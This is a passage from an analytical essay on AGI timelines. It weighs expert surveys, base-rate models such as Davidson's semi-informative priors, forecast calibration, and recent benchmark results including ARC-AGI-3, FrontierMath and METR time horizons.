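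Survey forecasts have been steadier. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave it a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. ESPAI's latest HLMI median is 2042 and LEAP's AGI median is 2050, both within the earlier 2040 to 2050 range, although both polls use more demanding definitions and asked different people. If experts always put AI the same distance away, a similar survey in 2026 would give a date in the 2050s or 2060s.

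These dates were therefore common before anyone had built a large language model. Experts in 2012 can't have chosen them out of doubt about scaling such models, so a similar date today doesn't by itself show that doubt. The similarity might mean that the earlier forecast was sound, or that experts have changed their minds too little.

Some more recent predictions about particular jobs have also failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later there was no sign that AI was about to replace them. Self-driving cars have also taken far longer than their developers expected, partly, according to Prospect, because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Both cases suggest that AI can do most of a job well long before it can do the whole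 job. But many recent forecasts have underestimated the speed of AI progress.

### Do researchers choose safe dates?

Armstrong and Sotala mention a popular explanation for why researchers predict AGI in 15 to 25 years, which is that such a date makes their work seem relevant but is too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. Counted from 2026, that range is 2041 to 2051, which includes the latest HLMI and LEAP medians.

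There is very little direct evidence for this explanation. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster of dates only weak evidence that experts prefer that range, and their motives can't be inferred from it. Someone who honestly thinks AGI is neither close nor very far away might well say "twenty years". A good test would compare the same researchers' public and anonymous predictions, but neither Armstrong and Sotala nor Grace had such data.

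Alexander writes that he prefers the later dates of one AI Futures Project forecaster to the earlier dates of another, "partly for cowardly Outside View reasons". The outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases. He also jokes that he chose ten years for the spread of AI so that experts wouldn't shout at him too much. But he is only one blogger, and his median is well before the 2040s.

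Reputation probably matters even less in the large surveys. AI Impacts publishes pooled results without names, so respondents have little to lose by giving an early date. People who speak publicly may have incentives in either direction. A company leader raising money, for example, might benefit from an early date.

### A base rate for AGI

Even if nobody slants their answers, the historical record might still justify a late forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculates how late it should be. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has learned only how much effort people put into AI each year and that AGI hasn't arrived. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

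The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in n attempts, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. If each year counts as an attempt, the rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of AI research and a 91% chance within the first ten. Davidson considers this absurdly optimistic, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly.

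He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/m. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + m). To find the chance of k more failures in a row, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure:

(n + m − 1)/(n + m) × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) × … × (n + m + k − 2)/(n + m + k − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves a simple formula for success within k years:

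P = 1 − (n + m − 1)/(n + m + k − 1)

To choose m, Davidson compares AGI with other kinds of achievement. Eleven major goals that scientific fields eventually reached took a median of 75 years, but this list leaves out the failures. Adjusting this comparison for them, he gets a conservative first-year chance of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he puts the chance below 1 in 130. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, though he doubts they resemble AGI. His preferred range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

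At the end of 2026, about 70 years have failed, and 24 remain until the end of 2050. With m = 300, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 1 − 369/393, or about 6%. The median is the year when k reaches n + m − 1:

| Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 25% | 2097 |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 2145 |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 3095 |

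Even Laplace's rule gives a median near the end of the century, so a forecaster with a median of 2050 must have added evidence about AI progress to this calendar-year base rate. Counting only from 2010, when Alexander dates the start of modern deep learning, doesn't remove the need for that evidence. A 2050 median would then require a first-year chance of 1 in 9, and Davidson thinks anything above 1 in 50 is hard to justify. Choosing 2010 also relies on knowing how well deep learning has worked.

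The formula also implies that past failures are weak evidence against AGI. If someone starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 300, seventy years without AGI lower it only to 1 in 370. A very low probability for the coming decades must therefore rest mostly on a prior belief that AGI was likely to take centuries.

Assuming that AGI requires many separate achievements also adds little to the case for caution. Davidson tried a model in which AGI needs 100 independent achievements, while keeping the same chance of success within the first century. With his central estimate, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, because success in the early years became less likely and more of the probability fell in later decades. The model doesn't specify how many of these achievements are still missing, so someone who knows that many remain could reasonably give a lower figure.

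### Counting computing power instead of years

AI research has far more people and computing power in 2026 than it had in 1956, so a calendar year may be a poor measure of effort. Davidson therefore also counts each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research as one attempt. Research effort in the United States has grown by about 4.3% a year on average, but he estimates that AI research grew by about 11% a year. Each year of AI research then counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years, and his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

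In another version, each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far counts as an attempt. Davidson assumes that doubling the total amount of research is equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. At ordinary growth rates, total research takes about 16 years to double, so each doubling of computing power is equivalent to about three years of research at those rates.

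Davidson estimates that computing power for the largest system doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, which counts as about 190 ordinary years of attempts. He expected another 11 to 21 doublings by 2036, depending on how much companies would spend, so the 16 years from 2020 would count as 37 to 69 ordinary years. This gives a 7% to 13% chance of AGI by 2036. His central estimate for this method is 15%, mainly because he also includes versions that exclude most of the failed attempts by starting the count much later, when computers first became powerful enough to compare with the brain.

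Even this method would put the median around 2100, rather than near 2050, if the computing power for the largest systems grew 3.6-fold every year. Counting from 1956, it gives AGI a 50% chance only after that computing power has doubled about 150 more times from 2020.

Davidson gives each way of counting a weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This yields an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, though plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the combined chance at about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

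### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their caution on how technologies spread. Narayanan says in his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He separates AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, according to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of another talk, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A better language model is an advance in methods, but someone still has to turn it into a product that works reliably, and organisations then have to change how they work.

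Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Prospect reports that these systems often fail in real use. The two researchers conclude that AI will take decades to transform most fields, even if language models keep improving quickly.

This is a forecast about AI's effects on society, the last of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. It gives little indication of when a company will first build AGI, so it can't support a late date for HLMI, which ESPAI defines by feasibility alone. It is more relevant to LEAP's date, because LEAP's question requires a system that is on sale and affordable. The forum essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* considers what the view implies for AI's abilities, and tentatively interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress towards AGI, or something very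 like it, over the next few decades.

Alexander expects AGI fairly soon but thinks adoption will be slow. Adding his ten-year estimate for adoption to his median date for AGI puts widespread use roughly in the mid-2040s. If adoption takes longer than that, he thinks regulation will most likely be the reason.

Another essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI a continuation of past technologies. AGI might, for example, plan a factory's new layout or train its workers, which electric motors couldn't do.

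### How much should a base rate count?

Davidson's method has a similar weakness, because its results depend on what one compares AGI with. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and every year since then counts as an attempt, Davidson's central estimate puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at only about 0.2%. If each year instead counts in proportion to economic growth, the years before 1956 amount to about 220 attempts and the chance is 2.7%. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum copy of Epoch AI's explainer, calls the method useless because there is no clear first attempt at AGI and no sensible way to give it a probability. Davidson considers all his arguments for the first-year chance fairly weak.

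He also leaves out evidence about how close AI already is to AGI, and intends others to add it. Under the formula, a forecaster who starts from a 6% chance of AGI by 2050 reaches 50% only if that evidence is about 15 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2050 as in one where it doesn't. Starting from the combined estimate of 11%, the evidence has to be only eight times as likely. For a median of 2034, it has to be about 46 times as likely, because the calendar-year base rate is only 2%.

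A ratio of 15 doesn't seem excessive. Davidson's imaginary recluse would know nothing about language models, and learning what they can do should change almost any forecast based on comparisons with mathematical conjectures. It is harder to say whether the evidence justifies a ratio of 46. Trends in AI's abilities are more directly relevant than the history of other technologies, but nobody knows whether they will continue all the way to AGI.

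Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. They thought Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would pass because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great disaster. The growth in AI's abilities may be more fragile, since it has depended on particular inventions such as the transformer and on investors' willingness to pay for ever larger systems.

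Sarma and colleagues point out that the field doesn't yet have resolved forecasts that could show which methods are well calibrated. Without that track record, it is harder to judge how much weight trends and base rates deserve. Forecasters can check their predictions about smaller milestones, but a good record on those doesn't guarantee a good forecast of AGI.

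## The case that long forecasts lag behind the evidence

Many forecasts about smaller milestones have now come due, and AI has usually reached those milestones earlier than predicted. This suggests that late AGI dates may also be too late, because forecasters have been slow to update them. If so, a median forecast of 2050 reflects slow updating more than the difficulty of AGI.

The ESPAI waves are the longest series of comparable dates, because AI Impacts has kept the same definition of HLMI since 2016.

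| Survey | Median year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059, or 2060 with later data cleaning | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years in the eight years between the first survey and the last, mostly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If the wait kept shrinking at its average rate since 2016, it would reach zero in about 2030. A researcher who expects this should already be giving a date near 2030.

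### Why revisions should be hard to predict

Events that well-calibrated forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. These forecasters shouldn't expect to keep revising their estimates in the same direction. If someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2045 but is sure they will say 50% next year, after seeing more progress, they already have a reason to say 50% and should say it now.

More generally, today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If q is the chance that the coming year's news points to earlier AGI, then:

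p(today) = q × p(after such news) + (1 − q) × p(after other news)

A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance, and sees an even chance of raising that estimate to 50%, must also see an even chance of lowering it to 30%. Someone who revises upwards year after year is probably reacting too little to new evidence each time.

Without evidence of faster progress, forecast dates for AGI should drift later as time passes, which makes repeated moves towards earlier dates slightly more surprising. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving in each coming year and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2050. If 2027 passes without AGI or any other news, the chance by the end of 2050 falls to 48.5% and the median moves to 2051.

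However, the rule applies to the average revision, so upward and downward revisions don't have to be equally common. Suppose a researcher thinks AI progress will probably stall at some point but doesn't know when. Each year there is a 75% chance that progress continues, which raises their probability of AGI by 2 percentage points, and a 25% chance that it stalls, which lowers it by 6. The average change is zero, but there is a 42% chance that they revise upwards three times in a row. We should expect such a researcher to make a series of small moves towards earlier dates until progress stalls.

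The ESPAI medians are also a weak test of calibration because there have been only three revisions. If each revision had been equally likely to move the median earlier or later, all three would have moved it earlier one time in eight. Different people answered each wave, so a change in the median needn't mean that anyone changed their mind. The largest revision followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were important new evidence, and a forecaster surprised by them was right to make a large revision.

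### Forecasts that events have settled

Forecasts with a known outcome are a more direct test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal result (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

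One such surprise could be bad luck, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

The tournament's superforecasters gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2050. The LEAP superforecasters' 2026 answers imply a little over 40%, if they were as confident as LEAP's experts that AGI will come before 2100. The definitions and the participants differ, but the change is large for four years.

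LEAP's short-term forecasts have also underestimated progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. According to Todd, the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

This miss was less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier leading models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Even so, luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because a model that could really solve only 14% of such problems would get five or more of the 15 right about 5% of the time.

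The largest forecasting error is in mathematical research. In the December 2024 ESPAI wave, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Formal validation could take years, but AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October.

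Todd was a LEAP panelist, and he explains why his own forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread test scores by expecting steady point gains, when early progress on a test often multiplies the score. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every half-year gives 10% after 18 more months, while doubling every half-year gives 32%.

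People with early AGI dates have made better short-term forecasts, though not perfect ones. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Late 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
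|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
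| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

They were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, but too optimistic about software repairs and far too optimistic about how much the public would worry. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old figure for OpenAI. Even threefold growth from the correct figure, though, would have given only $19 billion.

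The best-known public predictions have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger has settled five of the 11 it tracks, and only the one about the Olympiad came true. The other four were too early, including claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims, so this isn't a fair sample. Todd judges AI company leaders more kindly, saying that things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

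### Two forecasters who changed their minds

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project now have some of the earliest dates in the debate, but both once had late ones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median years for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A selection shows how far they have moved:

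| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the older entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for instance, is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave for 2040.

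Lifland is only one person, but his reasons fit the slow-updating account well. In 2021 he discounted early dates out of caution, because he thought people who work on AI and AI safety were biased towards them. The following year he moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050, partly because he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks.

The calibration rule also shows roughly how unusual Lifland's revisions were. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little more than a 10% chance by 2036. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, so his probability for 2036 had passed 50%. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% can reach 50% at most one time in five, because otherwise the average of their later probabilities would be above 10%. Lifland's change was therefore surprising, but some careful forecasters would make a change that large even if they never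 reacted too slowly to evidence.

Both men have revised their forecasts in both directions, as one would hope of people who follow the evidence. They moved to later dates during 2025. Kokotajlo cited a slowdown in pretraining and the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, while Lifland cited corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In April 2026 they moved their dates about a year and a half earlier because Kokotajlo and colleagues had seen faster progress in coding than they expected.

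### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The group's August 2026 forecast begins with the Automated Coder, its name for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers. The AI Futures Project estimates how much faster engineers work with AI and extrapolates that speed-up. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

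U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here U₀ is today's speed-up, t is the number of months from now, and d is the number of months it takes the part of the speed-up above 1 to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

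The starting figure is very uncertain. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's own employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 1.2 adds about a year to the forecast. The formula gives a date of 2045 only if the doubling time is more than four years instead of five months. Someone who expects AGI late therefore has to reject the trend altogether or, like Erdil, think that AGI would still be far off once AI work was automated.

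The group made separate estimates from AI companies' revenue and from METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. To allow for error, Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, gave the Automated Coder an 80% chance by January 2035, although his model put it near 90%.

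Since August, the group's forecasters have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Before that, they hadn't agreed on whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down, so the newer dates aren't quite comparable with the older ones.

METR's November report on Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now see a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, puts it in February 2027. The group published these results quickly and warns that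 the modelling may contain errors.

Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that other experts also moved to much earlier dates that month. Mowshowitz thinks many of these people were correcting an earlier failure to update. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. If he is right, people who forecast early dates were slow to update too. But they had some reason to wait for an outside estimate, since Anthropic was describing its own technology.

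### Dates that moved later

Researchers' dates have not always moved earlier. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report on a 2019 survey that re-surveyed participants in the 2016 ESPAI. They could match the answers of 49 people, whose median year for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, lengthening the expected wait from 46 years to 57. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant.

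The 2019 survey also included 289 researchers who had not taken part before. Their median forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents when Zhang and colleagues calculated both the same way. The new group were forecasting an easier target, since machines had to beat a typical paid worker on only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Yet researchers in 2019 expected many individual milestones much sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, the median year for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

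Researchers noticed faster progress on particular tasks but didn't apply it to the larger question, which could be a sign of slow updating. But they may instead have decided that such tasks require less general intelligence than they had thought. The survey had no question to distinguish these explanations, and its answers predate GPT-3. Still, these are the only researchers whom anyone has asked twice about HLMI in this way, and their dates moved in the opposite direction from what one would expect if they were updating slowly.

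Metaculus's forecast date for "weakly general AI" also moved later during 2025 and 2026, and stood at August 2028 in late July. The forecast question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a Turing test and an old video game. The date may have moved partly because nobody has arranged for one system to take them all.

Progress has also been slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August their estimate was 70–90%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the February figure relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, was only 17% of the scenario's prediction.

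That objection was a good one in February, but METR's November estimate, if correct, puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Revenue is also ahead. According to Todd, AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Even the slower estimates don't support a date in the 2040s. AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes superintelligence by the end of 2027. For the same events to take until 2045, progress would have to run at about a seventh of that pace.

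### Do errors about benchmarks carry over to AGI?

The argument that long forecasts lag behind the evidence starts with the fact that superforecasters and AI experts mostly underestimated progress. Random errors would have been too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. The same people, with the same habits of thought, produced the long AGI timelines. Someone who doubts that a trend will continue, or who projects steady percentage-point gains when scores are doubling, will predict each milestone on the way to AGI too late, and probably AGI as well.

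However, a person can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. Erdil gives benchmarks less weight as a guide to AGI, so a high score needn't change his date much. The AI Digest survey supports this distinction, since people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the year's progress about as well as those who expected it sooner. They did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

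Benchmarks also favour the kinds of work that AI does best. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve many parallel projects and millions of lines of code. Greenblatt had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy and cheap to check. According to Redwood Research, the real figure was about 20 times. On typical tasks inside AI companies, though, AI could handle only tasks a half to a third as long as those in METR's tests. An early success on an easily checked task may therefore be weak evidence that AI can do the rest of a job.

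A numerical example shows why people can draw such different conclusions from the same results. Suppose forecasters give AGI a 20% chance by 2035 if benchmarks are a good guide to general ability, and 15% if they aren't. AI then reaches top scores years earlier than expected. The chance of AGI by 2035 rises to 60% if benchmarks are a good guide, but stays at 15% if they aren't.

| Confidence that benchmarks are a good guide | AGI by 2035, before the results | After the results |
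|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 19.5% | 55.5% |

The forecasters nearly agree before they see the evidence and disagree widely afterwards, even though all of them have updated correctly. So a forecaster whose date barely moves after a run of surprising scores isn't necessarily being stubborn. But a forecaster in the top row should be able to name other results that would change their mind, and should revise their date when those results arrive.

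Revenue is a reasonable measure of AI's usefulness, because customers usually pay for what is useful to them. The LEAP superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. AI use at work has also grown faster than most LEAP panelists expected. AI assisted in 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. But most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right.

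## Whether scaling has supplied the abilities said to be missing

If AI lacks some ingredient of intelligence, there should be things it can't do, but claims about what AI can't do have often been wrong. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recalls that until about a decade ago anyone could list basic abilities that AI lacked, such as recognising an object in a picture or transcribing speech. AI systems have since matched people on the standard tests of both, and on many of the harder tests researchers wrote afterwards.

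Sceptics now point to AI's difficulties with unfamiliar abstract problems, advanced mathematics, long tasks, open-ended research and learning on the job. AI has made far more progress on some of these than on others.

### Unfamiliar abstract problems

ARC-AGI-2, the second version of François Chollet's test of how efficiently a system learns new skills, came out in March 2025. Like the original, it consists of coloured-grid puzzles, but a puzzle may combine several rules or have a rule that depends on context. The leading models at first scored in the low single digits, but in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%.

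On ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games instead of puzzles, the best score was below 1% in spring 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

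| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI had noticed something similar in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

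Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought an AI system might need much more exploration even when it could solve a game.

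ARC Prize counts only the actions a player takes in the game, while Chollet's formula for intelligence also counts what a system knows beforehand. Astra may have learned useful strategies from a vast amount of earlier training, which would give it an advantage like that of a person who has played thousands of puzzle games. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and are much simpler than the real world. But AI has largely overcome this weakness, at least as the first three ARC-AGI tests measure it.

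### Advanced mathematics

In December 2024, ESPAI respondents predicted that AI would need decades to solve a famous open problem. AI systems were still weak at the time on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of problems that take experts hours or days. The best score rose from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25% by October (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

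Progress since then has been much faster. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest problems in the collection, was about 5% in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98%. QbitAI puts the score at 97.6% on a corrected set of problems, and says that Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 too easy to distinguish the best models.

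AI systems are also proving new results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original conjecture.

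If this proof is correct, it will be hard to argue that current methods can't produce deep mathematics. A sceptic can still say that solving an existing problem is different from finding a new theory or deciding which questions are worth asking.

### Long tasks

Small error rates add up over many steps, so critics doubted that language models could manage long tasks. METR tests how AI systems perform on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a curve to the AI system's results. One can write the curve as:

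P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

P(t) is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and P is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The parameter b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizons have grown from seconds to days. The first five figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information.

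| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the upper limit of a system's ability, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails, and it had few of these left. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. People haven't completed all of these tasks, so METR has to estimate how long some of them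 would take a person.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a plausible systematic error in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. For a 40-hour horizon, the range would be 17 to 92 hours. The estimated doubling time barely changes, because the same error affects every model. At Faisal's figure of one doubling every 3.6 months, the error moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. But the doubling time would be wrong if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

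A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. Suppose b is 1 and the 50% horizon is 40 hours. The formula then gives these results:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 4.4 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes |

If the 50% horizon keeps doubling and b stays the same, the horizons at higher reliability levels double at the same rate, but AI reaches any given task length later at those levels. Going from 50% to 99% reliability on 40-hour tasks would take between six and seven doublings, or about two years at the current pace.

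Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Unlike much knowledge work, METR's tasks can be scored automatically, don't involve working with others, and are rarely ruined by a single mistake. These differences limit what the horizons show about whole jobs, but they don't make the trend meaningless, because AI has also improved at ordinary work.

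### Ordinary work

The broadest test of ordinary work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026). The researchers took their tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could save at least a tenth of the worker's time, which left out purely physical work. They then tested 41 models on 6,648 tasks, with up to two examples of each task, and gave each example to five of the models.

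People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept them without changes. About 50% scored at least 8, meaning they were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% scored 9, meaning they were better.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. When the success rate is about 60%, making a task ten times as long lowers the rate by six or seven percentage points. In the METR example above, by contrast, a system with a 50% chance at one length would have a 9% chance on a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues therefore reject the idea that whole groups of jobs will suddenly become automatable once AI can handle tasks of a certain length.

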